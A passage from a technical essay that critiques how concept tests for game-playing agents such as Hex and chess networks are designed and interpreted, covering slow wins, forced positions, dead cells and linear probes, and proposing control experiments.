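The models won 23 of the roughly 3,060 trials in which they started with a move other than the reference move. Some of the losses may have come from later mistakes, since the models usually lost even after the reference move. If every other first move had kept the win, and the models had then played as well as they did after the reference move, they would have won about 425 of these trials. This rough estimate suggests that only about one in twenty of the other moves kept the win. The true share is probably higher, because the stronger models chose the reference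 move more often and because a slower winning line is harder to finish. Even so, in most of the failed trials the first move seems to have thrown away the win.

The passes were misleading too. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the reference move in 45.1 per cent of its trials and won 22.1 per cent, while GPT-5.5 found it in 42.9 per cent and won 9.0 per cent. A test of the first move alone would have given these models scores two to five times as high as their win rates. So the win rate after a pass is worth checking even if the pass rate is high.

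The benchmark also sorts positions into two types, which should show whether a slow move is dangerous. In 106 positions, called threat races, Black could force checkmate if it were Black's turn, so a wasted move by Red can lose the game. In the other 13, called unopposed mates, the engine found no such threat, and a slow move causes a delay but does not by itself lose the game.

Chai and colleagues compare how failed trials ended in threat races and unopposed mates. In threat races, 81.8 per cent of the failures ended with Black checkmating Red or leaving it without a legal move. In unopposed mates, only 28.2 per cent did, and the rest ended in other ways, such as resignation or reaching the limit of 40 moves, counting both sides. This fits the idea that slow moves do more damage when the opponent has a threat, but it compares only failures. The win rate after a wrong first move in each type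 would be more telling, though it would be uncertain for unopposed mates because there are just 13 of them.

Still, few of the failures seem to have been slow wins cut short. When the models could see the board, only 29 of the 4,106 failed trials reached the move limit. Most wins were also direct, with 142 of the 178 taking exactly the number of moves that the engine had found in advance.

Repeating each trial showed how much the results varied. Gemini won 46 of the 119 positions at least once in three attempts, but only 7 in all three. In one position it won after playing the reference move and resigned after playing another. A tester needs this kind of comparison within a single position, but one pair of games is far too little evidence when results vary this much.

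### When slow wins turn into draws and losses

An agent that doesn't favor faster wins can also hurt its own results. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict Stockfish's estimated chance of winning after each move. The network plays chess without search by choosing the move with the highest predicted value. Its largest version reached grandmaster level in fast online games against humans.

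The training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100 per cent, however long it took. Against one human opponent, a smaller version of the network could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. The longer line would have been harmless if the network had followed it through, but the network has no memory of its earlier moves, so it could switch to a different winning plan each turn. Ruoss and colleagues report that it sometimes drew or lost games it was winning, because a small chance of a mistake on each move adds up over a long game. It also could not detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw.

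Their remedy was to use Stockfish. If the network and Stockfish both gave all five of the network's top moves a win probability above 99 per cent, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest. This helps in practice, but anyone testing the network for concepts should turn it off, because Stockfish partly chooses those moves.

The network's rating was 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. One possible explanation from Ruoss and colleagues is that humans tend to resign in hopeless positions, while programs play on and give the network a chance to spoil its win. They also suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. The first explanation matters for any test based on final results, because an early resignation can hide the network's inability to finish a won game.

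*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difficulty with SOLIS, a chess program that ranks moves by how far they lead towards positions it associates with winning. SOLIS treats a checkmate in one move and a checkmate in twenty as equally good. In one game against Stockfish, with both programs looking three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, SOLIS had many ways to win for several turns in a row. But it spent its last 34 moves shuffling its king and rook while Black advanced a pawn to within one square of promotion, and the game ended in a draw.

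Neither program was trained strictly to win, since both learned from Stockfish's evaluations, but their training ignored the length of a forced win, as a win-only objective does. Their draws show that a single wasted move can be harmless even when a habit of wasting moves turns a won game into a draw. A chess agent could therefore have a near-perfect outcome score and a noticeably lower final-result score. That gap would show a weakness in finishing games, which is a different problem from lacking the tested concept.

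### Scores that penalise extra moves

Some benchmarks deliberately penalize slowness. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes interactive puzzle games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal. For each level an agent completes, the scoring divides a human baseline number of actions by the agent's number and squares the result. An agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent. Actions taken while exploring count too, so extra actions may reflect slow learning as much as dawdling.

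*VISTA* (2026), which tests an AI system on the benchmark, gives the rest of the formula. An unfinished level scores zero, and no level can score more than 115 per cent. In the score for the whole game, level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. That score is capped at the weighted share of levels the agent completed.

Under these rules, an agent that slowly finishes every level can score lower than one that finishes very few. In a game with five levels whose weights add up to 15, an agent that finishes all five but uses ten times the baseline number of actions on each scores 1 per cent. An agent that finishes only the first level, at exactly the baseline, scores 1/15, or 6.7 per cent. An agent that finished every level with about 3.9 times the baseline number of actions would also score 6.7 per cent.

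This scoring method is sensible for measuring how efficiently an agent learns. *Schema* (2026), which evaluates another system on the 25 public games, describes the score as a combination of completion and efficiency. But the combined number can't separate slow solutions from unsolved levels. *VISTA* also reports total actions to distinguish runs with the same score. That helps to compare their efficiency, but a high total could come from finishing levels slowly or from getting stuck. A reader needs the number of levels completed to tell which happened, just as a reader of a concept test needs the number of failed trials that the agent went on to win.

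## Testing again where only the concept wins

Rescoring the failed trials shows whether the agent's unexpected moves did any harm. If they didn't, the tester still can't tell whether the agent could have used the concept, because it didn't need the concept to win. A better test changes the positions so that only the expected move wins. Lovering and colleagues built their main Hex tests from forced positions like these because they had seen the agent waste moves in won games and did not want to count slow wins as failures.

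### The agent and the seven patterns

Most of their results come from the agent described earlier, whose network has eight layers of 512 units each. The researchers tested it at 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the network from different stages of training. They also tested three other agents that Jones had trained, with two to eight layers. Two of these matched its 92 per cent win rate against MoHex. The third had eight layers but only 256 units in each, and won 77 per cent.

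The tests cover seven useful patterns. Four of them, the bridge and the larger crescent, trapezoid and span, connect stones in the interior of the board. The three larger patterns contain bridges and give their owner several ways to connect. A fifth, the edge pattern, guarantees a link from a single stone to a nearby edge.

The other two come from ladders. In a Hex ladder, one player keeps pushing towards an edge and the other keeps blocking, so two lines of stones grow side by side. A bottleneck is a position where the defender can hold off the attack. Each block adds a stone to a chain that will eventually cross the board and win, but missing one block loses the game. In a ladder escape, the attacker already has a stone in the ladder's path. When the ladder reaches that stone, the attacker has two ways to connect and the defender can stop only one.

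The researchers used 100 boards per pattern and three random seeds. Each agent comes from a single training run, so the seeds don't measure how much the results would change if someone trained the agent again.

### How to build a forced position

Lovering and colleagues generated the boards with a program. It places the smallest arrangement of stones forming the pattern at a random spot on the board. It joins the owner's stones to the owner's two edges, so the pattern is the only gap left in the chain. It also joins the opponent's stones to the opponent's edges, so the opponent will win if the owner replies wrongly. Finally, it adds random stones to produce a valid position.

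Here is an invented example for the bridge, on a 5×5 board instead of 9×9. Black (●) owns the top and bottom edges, White (○) owns the left and right, and it is White's turn.

```
· · ● · ·
 · · ● · ·
  ○ a b ○ ○
   · ● · · ·
    · ● · · ·
```

Black's chain has one gap, the bridge formed by a and b, and White's line across the middle row lacks the same two cells. White plays a and now needs only b. Black can then win at once by playing b, which joins the upper and lower black stones. If Black plays anywhere else, White plays b and wins at once. Black can't win by another route, because every route from top to bottom crosses the middle row, and b is the only empty cell left in it. The random stones would go on some of the dots, where they can't affect the result.

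A player that moves at random would hardly ever pass this test. On a 9×9 board, the two chains in a position like this fill at least 16 cells, which leaves at most 65 legal moves. If the random stones reduce that to 60, it would pass 1 time in 60, or 1.7 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the three-bridge position.

### What happened over training

Lovering and colleagues plot the pass rates over training. They report that by the end, the main agent could use all seven patterns to win games, and the other three agents had learned to use them too. The main agent improved about halfway through training. The pass rate of the full agent, which includes search, rose before that of the policy alone.

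So for part of its training, the agent could pass forced tests that its policy would have failed. A pass with search therefore doesn't show that the network had already learned the right reply. But the same network produces the value estimate, and the researchers point out that this estimate could have carried information about a pattern before the search used it.

Another curve, which rose even earlier, shows how often the expected move scored more than one standard deviation above the average for all moves. For the bridge, this early signal turned into correct play about 60 per cent of the way through training. The researchers call what the agent learned before then "pre-conceptual" information. But this standard is easy to meet. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent of moves meet it, which is nine or ten out of 60. The expected move could meet it on every board while the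 agent always played something else. The curve shows that the network was starting to favor the right part of the board, or the right sort of move, and perhaps no more than that.

The agent's overall playing strength rose during the same period. We would expect this if the patterns help it win, but it also means we can't use the timing to distinguish learning about bridges from getting better at Hex in general.

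### The same tests without the connected defender

Lovering and colleagues repeated the tests for the bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span and edge patterns without connecting the opponent's stones to the opponent's edges, so a wrong reply no longer lost automatically. The pass rates were lower than on the forced boards. They attributed this to the agent taking a longer route to victory, "not necessarily" to a failure to recognize that the expected move wins.

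This explanation fits the earlier argument about ties between winning moves, and I would expect it to account for many of the failures.

 This is only an expectation, though, because the lower pass rates have at least two other possible causes.

One explanation is that some of the stray moves lost. With White's stones disconnected, a wrong reply is no longer guaranteed to lose, but it still can, because Black may not have a move to spare once White has played into the bridge. Whether Black does depends on where the random stones fell.

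White's connected line may also make the answer easier to find. It rules out slower wins, but it also adds a row of white stones that points straight at the expected move. An agent could do better on the forced boards because of this extra clue, even if it wasn't pursuing a slower win on the others.

A tester could separate these explanations by looking at each failed trial on the unforced boards.

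| Why the agent failed | Position after its move | Did the search try the expected move? | Same board with White's line connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other wins had the same value | Still won | Yes, and scored it 1 | Pass |
| It needed White's line as a clue | Won or lost | Rarely or never | Pass |
| It misses the pattern either way | Won or lost | Rarely or never | Fail |

The third column works for bridge boards because the expected move ends the game, so a search that tried it even once recorded a win. For larger patterns, where the game may continue after the right reply, the tester would have to compare value estimates.

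The simplest check is again to play out the failed trials, with MoHex as White. If the agent won nearly all of them, slower routes to a win would explain the failures. Lovering and colleagues report the lower pass rates without win rates for the failed trials, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

### What a forced failure shows

Lovering and colleagues conclude that an agent that fails on a forced board cannot use the concept. Such a failure is much stronger evidence of this than a failure on an unforced board, but their conclusion still goes a little too far.

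The agent might respond correctly to a pattern in some parts of the board and not in others. Its network receives the board as a flat list of cells and has to learn from play which cells are neighbours. A bridge near a corner has the same shape as a bridge in the centre, but the two activate different inputs, and the network could handle one well and the other badly. The program puts each pattern in a random place, so a pass rate of 90 per cent could come from an agent that fails occasionally everywhere or from one that always fails in the same small region.

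Breaking the results down by location would help tell these apart. The tester could also rotate each failed board by half a turn. This swaps Black's top and bottom edges and White's left and right edges, so the game stays the same. If the agent passes on the rotated board, it can use the pattern but does not do so reliably.

A failure can also depend on the search budget, as some of Leela Chess Zero's endgame mistakes did. So a failure where only the concept wins shows that this network, with this much search, did not find the winning reply at this location. Repeated failures across locations and search budgets would justify the researchers' stronger conclusion.

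### Passing without the concept

Forcing makes failures easier to interpret but passes harder. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass all these tests by following a single rule, which is to interrupt an opponent who is about to complete a winning chain. On the example board, even a player who had never heard of a bridge would see that White needs only b.

Black can also find b with very little search, by checking whether any move wins immediately. Suppose a network has learned nothing, so it gives 60 legal moves equal priors and every unfinished position a value of 0. Under the standard visit rule, the search tries each move once until it reaches b, which ends the game with a value of 1. It then spends all its remaining visits on b. Even if the search tries b last, b gets 5 of the 64 visits and every other move gets 1, so an agent that plays the most-visited move would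 pass the test every time.

The real agent's search divides its visits differently, so this is not a prediction of its pass rate. The agent's pass rate rose as the network improved, with a search budget of 64 nodes, which also suggests that search alone was not enough. However, a half-trained network can do worse than one with no knowledge, because it can steer the search in the wrong direction. If all the values found in the search were equal, and the network gave one wrong move a prior of 0.9 and the winning move, b, a prior below about 0.014, the standard search would use all 64 visits without trying b. The improvement during training might therefore reflect knowledge of bridges, or it may only mean that the network had stopped giving b a prior too low for the search to try it.

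The policy's pass rate also rose, and the policy uses no search, so the network itself must have learned something that picks out the right cell. But this could be a general tendency to fill the last gap in a chain.

The larger patterns provide better evidence. If Black's correct reply leaves a bridge to defend, Black wins only after White attacks the bridge and Black answers. With 60 empty cells, there are 60 × 59 × 58, or 205,320, sequences of three moves, so a search with 64 nodes can't check them all. The search needs a network that already suggests good moves or recognizes good positions. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the agent represents a crescent or a span as such, but it is harder to attribute to luck in the search.

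Another drawback of forcing is that the boards are artificial. This can lower the pass rate because the boards are unfamiliar, but it can also raise it when two nearly complete chains cross at a single pattern and make the answer obvious.

### Do the differences between patterns answer the objection?

Lovering and colleagues give two replies to the objection about blocking. They point out that pass rates differ between patterns, which suggests the choice of pattern matters, although they admit the rates are similar. They also argue that the agent would still have to use the pattern as part of interrupting the opponent's chain.

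Before reading much into the differences, we need to know how large a difference chance could produce. For a pass rate *p* measured on *n* independent boards, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 75 passes in 100, the standard error is 0.043, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 66.5 to 83.5 per cent. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 65.7 to 82.5 per cent. If two patterns both have true pass rates near 75 per cent, chance alone could easily make their measured rates differ by up to 12 percentage points. If each of the three seeds supplied a fresh set of 100 boards, for 300 in total, the interval would narrow to about 70 to 80 per cent, and the difference due to chance would fall to about 7 points. For pass rates near 95 per cent, these differences are about 6 points with 100 boards and 3.5 with 300.

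These intervals account only for the randomness in sampling boards from the same program. They don't account for differences between those boards and real games, or between this agent and another trained the same way.

Pass rates could differ between patterns by more than chance even if the agent knew only how to block, because the blocking move is easier to find in some patterns than in others. On a bridge board it ends the game, while on a board with a larger pattern the agent may have to choose between several blocks and look further ahead.

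The second reply is stronger for the larger patterns, where a successful block has to preserve one of several connections. It is weak for the bridge, because once White has played a, only a one-cell gap remains, and the agent doesn't need to know that the gap used to be a bridge.

### Controls that would help

The controls in this part are proposals and don't come from the Hex study. The most direct is a matched board that requires the same move but has never contained the pattern. Here is the earlier example after White plays a, followed by a matched board, with Black to move in both.

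```
Bridge board            Matched board

· · ● · ·               · · ● · ·
 · · ● · ·               · · ● · ·
  ○ ○ b ○ ○               ○ ○ b ○ ○
   · ● · · ·               · · ● · ·
    · ● · · ·               · · ● · ·
```

The matched board has the same white stones, but the lower black stones are one cell further to the right. Black still has to play b, or White wins. But only one cell could ever have joined the two black groups directly, so there was no bridge. If the agent passes equally often on both types of board, the test measures how well it closes gaps. If it does clearly better on the bridge boards, it has probably learned something about that arrangement of stones.

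Another control keeps White's line as a clue but removes the danger of wasting a move. The tester adds a second gap to the line, d, and places black stones so that filling either b or d wins at once. Every legal move now preserves Black's win, because if White fills one gap, Black wins by filling the other. If the agent still fills b or d almost every time, White's line was probably guiding it on the original boards. If its pass rate drops to the level of the unforced tests, the difference between forced and unforced positions probably came from the danger.

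The tester should also vary the search budget, starting with the policy alone and increasing it in steps to 64 nodes and well beyond. A pass without search shows that the policy already favors the move. A pass that first appears at 16 nodes, for example, shows that the network combined with a short search can find it. To measure what the search alone contributes, the tester can run it with equal priors and a value of 0 for every unfinished position. If this version passes most of the bridge boards, the trained agent's passes with search are weak evidence of what its network has learned.

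These controls all test the reply to an attack, but a bridge mainly helps before one, when Black can play elsewhere because the link will hold. A more demanding test would have an intact bridge and an urgent point elsewhere, so that filling the bridge would lose. White would still be several moves from finishing a chain, so the agent couldn't find the right move just by blocking an immediate win. A solver could confirm that the urgent point was the only winning move.

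### Test positions from real games

*Experiments with Hex in OpenSpiel and AlphaZero* (Daliri, 2022), a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, takes a different approach that avoids both slow-win failures and artificial boards. Daliri trained AlphaZero-style agents on 6×6 and 8×8 boards and assembled test positions to measure their strength. An agent scores on a position if it plays any move that MoHex's solver has proved to be winning.

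The positions came from games between Daliri's best agent and MoHex, 1,000 on each board size. Only 75 of the 6×6 games were unique, yielding 1,344 different positions, and 468 of the 8×8 games were unique, yielding 10,547. Daliri had the solver evaluate the legal moves to find every winning one, starting with positions near the end of the games and reusing those results for earlier positions.

Daliri then selected positions across different stages of the game that had few winning moves and took the solver a long time. The final suite has 200 positions on 6×6, with one to five winning moves each, and 500 on 8×8, with two to four. On the larger board, Daliri left out positions with a single winning move because that move is often fairly obvious. The bridge boards in the concept tests would have failed this criterion, which is another reason not to treat them as a demanding test.

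Each agent made its choices with 1,000 search simulations. The table gives the highest score any checkpoint reached, with Black or White to play.

| Board | Ordinary self-play | Best agent with varied openings |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6, Black | 85% | 100% |
| 6×6, White | 89% | 100% |
| 8×8, Black | 48.4% | 72.8% |
| 8×8, White | 52.0% | 75.6% |

Taking the best of 101 or 201 checkpoints somewhat inflates the scores. Failures are still easy to interpret, because an agent that misses every proven winning move has given up the win. The best 8×8 agent did this in about a quarter of the positions, and a preference for slow wins can't explain it.

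The second column of scores is also relevant to unfamiliar boards. Daliri suspected that ordinary self-play taught the agents too little about uncommon positions, so four of the five agents on each board size started their training games from randomly chosen openings of one to three moves. All four outperformed the fifth agent on both board sizes, although on 8×8 the one trained only on two-move openings improved much less than the others. With only one agent for each training method, some of the differences may be due to luck. But the overall pattern suggests that a Hex agent can miss winning moves because its training games had too little variety, and on a program-built board this weakness could look like a missing concept.

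The Alberta suite can't identify a missing concept either, because its positions aren't labelled with any patterns, such as bridges or ladders. A tester could add labels by searching the positions for known patterns and checking whether the win depends on each one. For a bridge, the tester would play the winning move, place a white stone in one of the bridge's two cells, and use the solver to find the result with White to move. If Black loses, the win relied on the bridge. Positions that pass this check would come from real games, have proven answers and test a named pattern.

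## Tests of moves the agent should avoid

Each of the seven patterns in the forced tests calls for a particular move. Lovering and colleagues also tested dead cells and captured cells, where a player should not move. Concepts like these are much harder to test because a random player usually passes. With 60 legal moves, a random player answers an attacked bridge correctly only once in 60 tries, but it avoids a dead cell 98.3 per cent of the time. A single pass on the bridge board is therefore 60 times as likely from a player that always replies correctly as from a random one. On dead-cell boards, with one move tested per board, it would take about 180 passes in a row for the result to be even 20 times as likely from a player that always avoids dead cells as from a random one.

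A tester can get more data from each board by watching the cell for longer, but then the test includes many moves that don't affect the result.

### The dead-cell and captured-cell tests

Lovering and colleagues generated boards with dead or captured cells. They relied on small patterns known to make a cell dead, because it can be difficult to work out whether an arbitrary cell is dead. The agent played each board to the end against itself and passed only if neither side ever placed a stone on any of the dead or captured cells. They used the same agents and number of boards per concept as in the other tests.

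The agent improved during training, but at the end it still filled one of the cells in about 25 per cent of the tests.

### When a wasted move is free

Filling a dead cell amounts to passing. Henderson and Hayward point out that every Hex position is a win for Black whoever moves next, a win for White whoever moves next, or a win for whichever player moves next. Assuming perfect play afterwards, filling a dead cell turns a win into a loss in the third case and doesn't change the result in the first two.

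Many moves in a self-play game are free, meaning that the choice of move does not change who wins. Hex has no draws, so one side is always losing, and every legal move that side has loses. If neither side makes a mistake, every other move is like this until the game ends. The winning side can also waste a move whenever the loser's last stone made no threat. So these positions were not forced, and the precaution Lovering and colleagues took with the other seven patterns does not protect these two tests.

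Chess experts have objected to similar moves. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), AlphaZero, playing Black, pushes a pawn to force a draw. A grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", because Black could have played on without risk and hoped for an error. The paper explains that AlphaZero does not distinguish between moves that hold the draw. A test based on the grandmaster's advice would count the pawn push as a failure, even though it did not change the result under perfect play. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) similarly excuses AlphaZero for passing up a tempting rook check in a won position, on the grounds that a slower win is still a win. That explanation may be right, but anyone could give it after the fact for any odd move in a won game.

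### Captured cells need a different answer key

An agent can always avoid dead cells without hurting its result. If only dead cells were left on the board, changing their colours one at a time could never change the winner, so the same player would win even if the opponent got all of them. That player's chain must therefore already be complete, which means the game is over. Until the game ends, there is always a live cell to play, and Henderson and Hayward note that a player with a winning strategy always has one that never uses a dead cell.

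Playing in one's own captured cells usually has the same effect as passing, but Seymour's exception applies when the winner needs one of those cells to complete the chain. On boards where this happens, even a perfect player would fail the test.

A stone in the opponent's captured cells can also be harmless while the game is still undecided. Suppose White is to move and can win at w, and Black's chain reaches the bottom edge through a captured pair, a and b. White plays a first. If Black ignores this and takes w, White plays b, cuts the chain off from the edge and wins. Black therefore has to answer at b, and White then takes w. White's first stone neither helps nor hurts White, because Black has to use a turn answering it. If Black did not need the pair, Black could take w at once, and White would have wasted a turn.

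A fair captured-cell test would not penalise a player for completing a chain or answering an intrusion, and it would measure whether each intrusion wasted a turn. The single 25 per cent figure for both concepts doesn't account for any of this.

### Two explanations for the failures

In a later summary of the study, Lovering and colleagues list among their main findings that the agent "does not fully master negative concepts", their term for dead and captured cells. This describes a weakness, but further on they say the failures probably come from a loss that doesn't reward speed. If so, the agent may recognise dead cells perfectly well.

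These explanations predict different behaviour. If the agent is indifferent, it should fill dead cells when its value estimate is near 1 or −1 and avoid them when the game is close. If it doesn't recognise dead cells, it should sometimes fill them in close games too, and lose games as a result. The weaker probe scores for these concepts somewhat support the second explanation.

The obvious check is to sort the failures by the agent's value estimate at the time. The paper, its supplement and the later summary don't report this split. Lovering and colleagues link to their code, results and example boards, so readers should be able to rerun the tests and record the values.

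This requires counting moves as well as failures. Most of a playout may take place after the game is decided, so failures would cluster there even if the agent were equally likely to fail on every move. Here is an invented example with 100 playouts, 25 failures and 1,750 moves made while the dead cell was still empty.

| Value estimate before the move | Moves | Failures if equally careless throughout | Failures if only indifferent |
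|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 or −1 | 1,400 | 20 | 25 |
| In between | 350 | 5 | 0 |

Both agents have most of their failures in the top row, but they differ in the bottom row. With 25 failures, an agent that was equally careless in every row would have none there by luck only about 0.4 per cent of the time. If only 5 per cent of the moves fell in that row, that chance would be about 28 per cent, and 25 failures would be too few to tell the agents apart.

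The agent's value estimate can also be wrong. If the agent fills a dead cell because it wrongly evaluates the position as already won, this table will make the move look harmless even though it loses the game. A solver can identify these cases by checking whether the position was decided.

An agent may avoid dead cells when a wasted move would change the result and fill them when it wouldn't. We would expect this from an agent that recognises dead cells but is indifferent to moves that don't affect the result. However, it doesn't prove that the agent recognises them, because an agent whose network doesn't represent dead cells could behave the same way. In a close position, its search can find that a move on a dead cell loses by giving the opponent a free turn.

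A network might also learn to avoid pointless moves if its training penalised them directly. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions Litman's finding that one small component of Maia-3, a chess model that imitates human players, helps to suppress "aimless" knight moves. Human players tend to avoid such moves even in won games, so training a model to predict human moves discourages them. The Hex agent's training discourages a wasted move only where it could change the result.

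### What a 25 per cent failure rate means over a whole game

The whole-game criterion makes the agent look more careless than it would on any single move. If it has the same chance *q* of filling the cell on each of *m* moves, its pass rate is

(1 − *q*)^*m*

A pass rate of 75 per cent over 20 moves, counting both sides, gives a *q* of about 1.4 per cent. The figure of 20 moves is illustrative, and changing it would change *q* considerably.

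| Moves in the playout (illustrative) | Failure rate per move if 25% of playouts fail | Pass rate if the agent fails on 1.4% of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 87% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 75% |
| 40 | 0.7% | 56% |

An agent could therefore raise its pass rate by finishing games sooner, without getting better at recognising dead cells. Some of the improvement during training might have come from shorter games. A tester can rule this out by reporting failures per move, or by stopping every playout after the same number of moves.

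For the same reason, we can't compare these pass rates directly with those for bridges. The bridge test requires one correct reply. If it required 20 in a row, an agent that replied correctly 98.6 per cent of the time would also score about 75 per cent.

We also need to know how a player with no knowledge of Hex would do. Suppose a board has 40 empty cells and random play fills 20 of them before the game ends. A given cell stays empty half the time, so a random player would pass half the dead-cell tests. A captured pair stays empty less often, because both cells have to survive:

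(20/40) × (19/39) ≈ 24 per cent

With these illustrative numbers, a 75 per cent pass rate is moderately better than chance for one dead cell and much better for a captured pair. The baseline also depends on the length of the game. Random players seldom build a chain efficiently, and if they filled 30 of the 40 cells, they would leave a given cell empty only a quarter of the time. The tester should run a random player on the test boards and count how often it fills the cells within the number of moves the agent took.

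Beating the random player is still weak evidence that the agent recognises dead cells. A strong agent spends most of its moves on a few important cells, so it leaves most others empty, dead or not. A better baseline is how often it fills live cells of no immediate use on the same boards. If it also fills those in 25 per cent of playouts, it is treating the dead cell like any other unimportant one.

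### Why forcing does not solve the problem

Forced positions made the bridge results easier to interpret, and the tester could use them here too by choosing undecided positions, in which filling a dead cell always loses against perfect play. Indifference between moves with the same outcome would then no longer explain a failure.

But passing the test would show very little. If only one of 60 legal moves wins, an agent that finds it has avoided the dead cell, but also 58 other losing moves, most of them on live cells. As on the bridge boards, it could have found the winning move by blocking or by search, without knowing that the cell is dead.

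The failures are a little more useful. If an agent that misses the winning move chooses the dead cell much more often than the other losing moves, it probably has a preference for that cell. But a competent agent will make few such mistakes, so collecting enough of them would take a very large set of boards. It is more efficient to measure the probability the agent gives the dead cell on every board, including those where it plays something else.

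### A proposed test with matched dead and live cells

A better test would compare two nearly identical boards, with the cell dead on one and live on the other. The Hex study did not use this design. Here is a pair that differs only in the position of one white stone.

```
Dead             Live

   ● ●              ● ●
  ● x ·            ● x ·
   · ○              ○ ·
```

On both boards, x touches three black stones, one white stone and two empty cells. On the left, x is dead because it can't give either player a new link. Whatever colours the empty cells become, the black stones around x will form a single chain, and so will the white ones. On the right, White could take the empty cell beside x and Black the one below it. Black could then play x to connect the lower stone to the other three, or White could play x to join the two white stones.

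The connection also has to matter on the whole board. The tester can prove that x is live by filling in the rest of the board so that the colour of x decides the winner. In the dead version, the local pattern is enough to prove that x is dead.

The tester would then put each pair into a larger position and use a solver to check two conditions. The first is that both boards are undecided, which the solver can confirm by finding that whichever player moves next wins. The second is that playing x loses on the live board too, since otherwise the agent might favour the live cell just because it wins. Daliri has already used MoHex's solver to evaluate moves on smaller boards in positions from real games, and such positions would also make good starting points here.

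*New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune* (Fabiano and Hayward, 2020) gives further patterns that could help to find candidates. These patterns identify empty cells that a solver can fill in without changing who wins under perfect play, but not all such cells are dead. For example, filling a captured pair with its owner's stones doesn't change the winner, but filling it with the opponent's stones could. The tester would have to check each candidate against the definition of a dead cell.

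The tester records the probability that the policy gives to x on each board, so the agent doesn't need to play a move. The tester runs no search, because a search could reveal that x wastes a turn even if the policy doesn't reflect this. Suppose the policy gives x a probability of 1 per cent on the live boards and 0.1 per cent on the dead ones. These differ by a factor of ten, but a test of single moves would be unlikely to show the difference, because the agent would rarely play x on either board. Equal probabilities would mean that the policy did not treat the cells differently.

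With 100 independent pairs, a policy that can't tell the boards apart should give x the lower probability on the dead board about 50 times, and usually between 40 and 60. But the policy might react to the white stone's position for some reason unrelated to dead cells. As a control, the tester can move the white stone as before but remove the same black stone next to x from both boards, which makes x live in both. If x's probability changes as much in these pairs as in the originals, the white stone's position explains the result. The solver has to check the new boards too, since removing a stone could decide the game.

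The tester may choose pairs so obvious that a crude rule of thumb is enough to pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) offers a possible way to avoid this, since it used a weaker chess model to generate altered positions automatically for experiments on Leela's network. In Hex, a tester could screen the pairs with an early checkpoint of the agent and keep those where this weak policy gives x about the same probability on both boards. If the final policy separates the boards in those pairs, it has learned something that the early one lacked.

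A clear difference on undecided boards, together with frequent dead-cell moves in decided games, would be good evidence for indifference. It would mean that the policy gives the dead cell a lower probability when a wasted move loses, and that the agent plays there when the move can't change the result. If the policy showed no difference on undecided boards, indifference would be a poor explanation, because those are the positions where training gave the agent an incentive to avoid the move. The network might still encode the concept without using it in its policy.

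A second check uses the value estimate instead of the agent's preferred move. The tester could take an undecided board with two dead cells, put a black stone on one and a white stone on the other, and then swap the stones. The swap changes neither the number of stones of each colour nor the result under perfect play, so the value estimate should barely change. For comparison, the tester could also swap two stones on live cells. If the estimate changes just as much for both swaps, the network is probably not treating the dead cells as irrelevant.

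## Looking for the concept inside the network

When an agent fails a concept test and still wins, we often can't tell from its moves alone whether it lacks the concept or just didn't need it. If Black ignores a bridge in a won position, but a probe detects the bridge in the network's activations, ignorance becomes a less likely explanation. The Hex study probed for the same nine patterns that it tested in play, so we can compare the two kinds of result.

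### How the Hex probes worked

Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each pattern, using about 2,000 to train the probes and 500 to test them. To make a board with a bridge, their program placed the bridge's stones somewhere on an empty board and scattered enemy stones around them. To make a board without one, it kept the same number of stones but moved the bridge's stones to random cells. In a second version of each set, chains of stones joined the pattern to its owner's edges, so that using the pattern was enough to win. The researchers call a pattern short-term on these connected boards and long-term on the others.

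The researchers trained a separate linear probe on the raw board and on each layer of the network. A linear probe multiplies every number in a layer by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the concept as present if the total is high enough. A probe on the raw board should detect bridges poorly because it can only give a weight to each cell, while a bridge depends on the positions of two stones relative to each other and can appear almost anywhere. If a probe succeeds on a later layer, the network has already combined some of the information from separate cells.

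The control boards, with their cells shuffled in a fixed way, help show whether the network learned to do this. Before training, the Hex network has random weights and no information about which cells touch, so a shuffled board should be about as easy to read as a real one. Selectivity, the gap between the two probes' accuracies, should then be close to zero. After training, a clearly positive gap means the network has learned something about how the cells fit together.

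That something need not be specific to bridges. The researchers also compared the weights that the first layer gives to each cell. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board. A network that has learned the board's layout might make any compact arrangement of stones easier for a probe to detect, including arrangements that no player cares about. A tester could check this by probing for a meaningless pattern of the same size, such as two stones a fixed distance apart that do not form a connection. If the probe detects that pattern just as well, its success with bridges is weak evidence that the network has learned about bridges in particular.

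### Which patterns the probes could read

Selectivity was high for the short-term patterns and slightly lower for the long-term ones. The probes worked best on short-term patterns in the final layers and on long-term patterns in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest that detecting short-term patterns may require information from the whole board, which takes more layers to assemble, or that the network may use them directly to choose a move.

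On the connected boards, however, a short-term pattern always comes with a nearly finished chain, and the network has to recognise such chains to estimate who will win. Unless the boards without the pattern were equally close to a win, the probe could have scored well by detecting that Black was winning.

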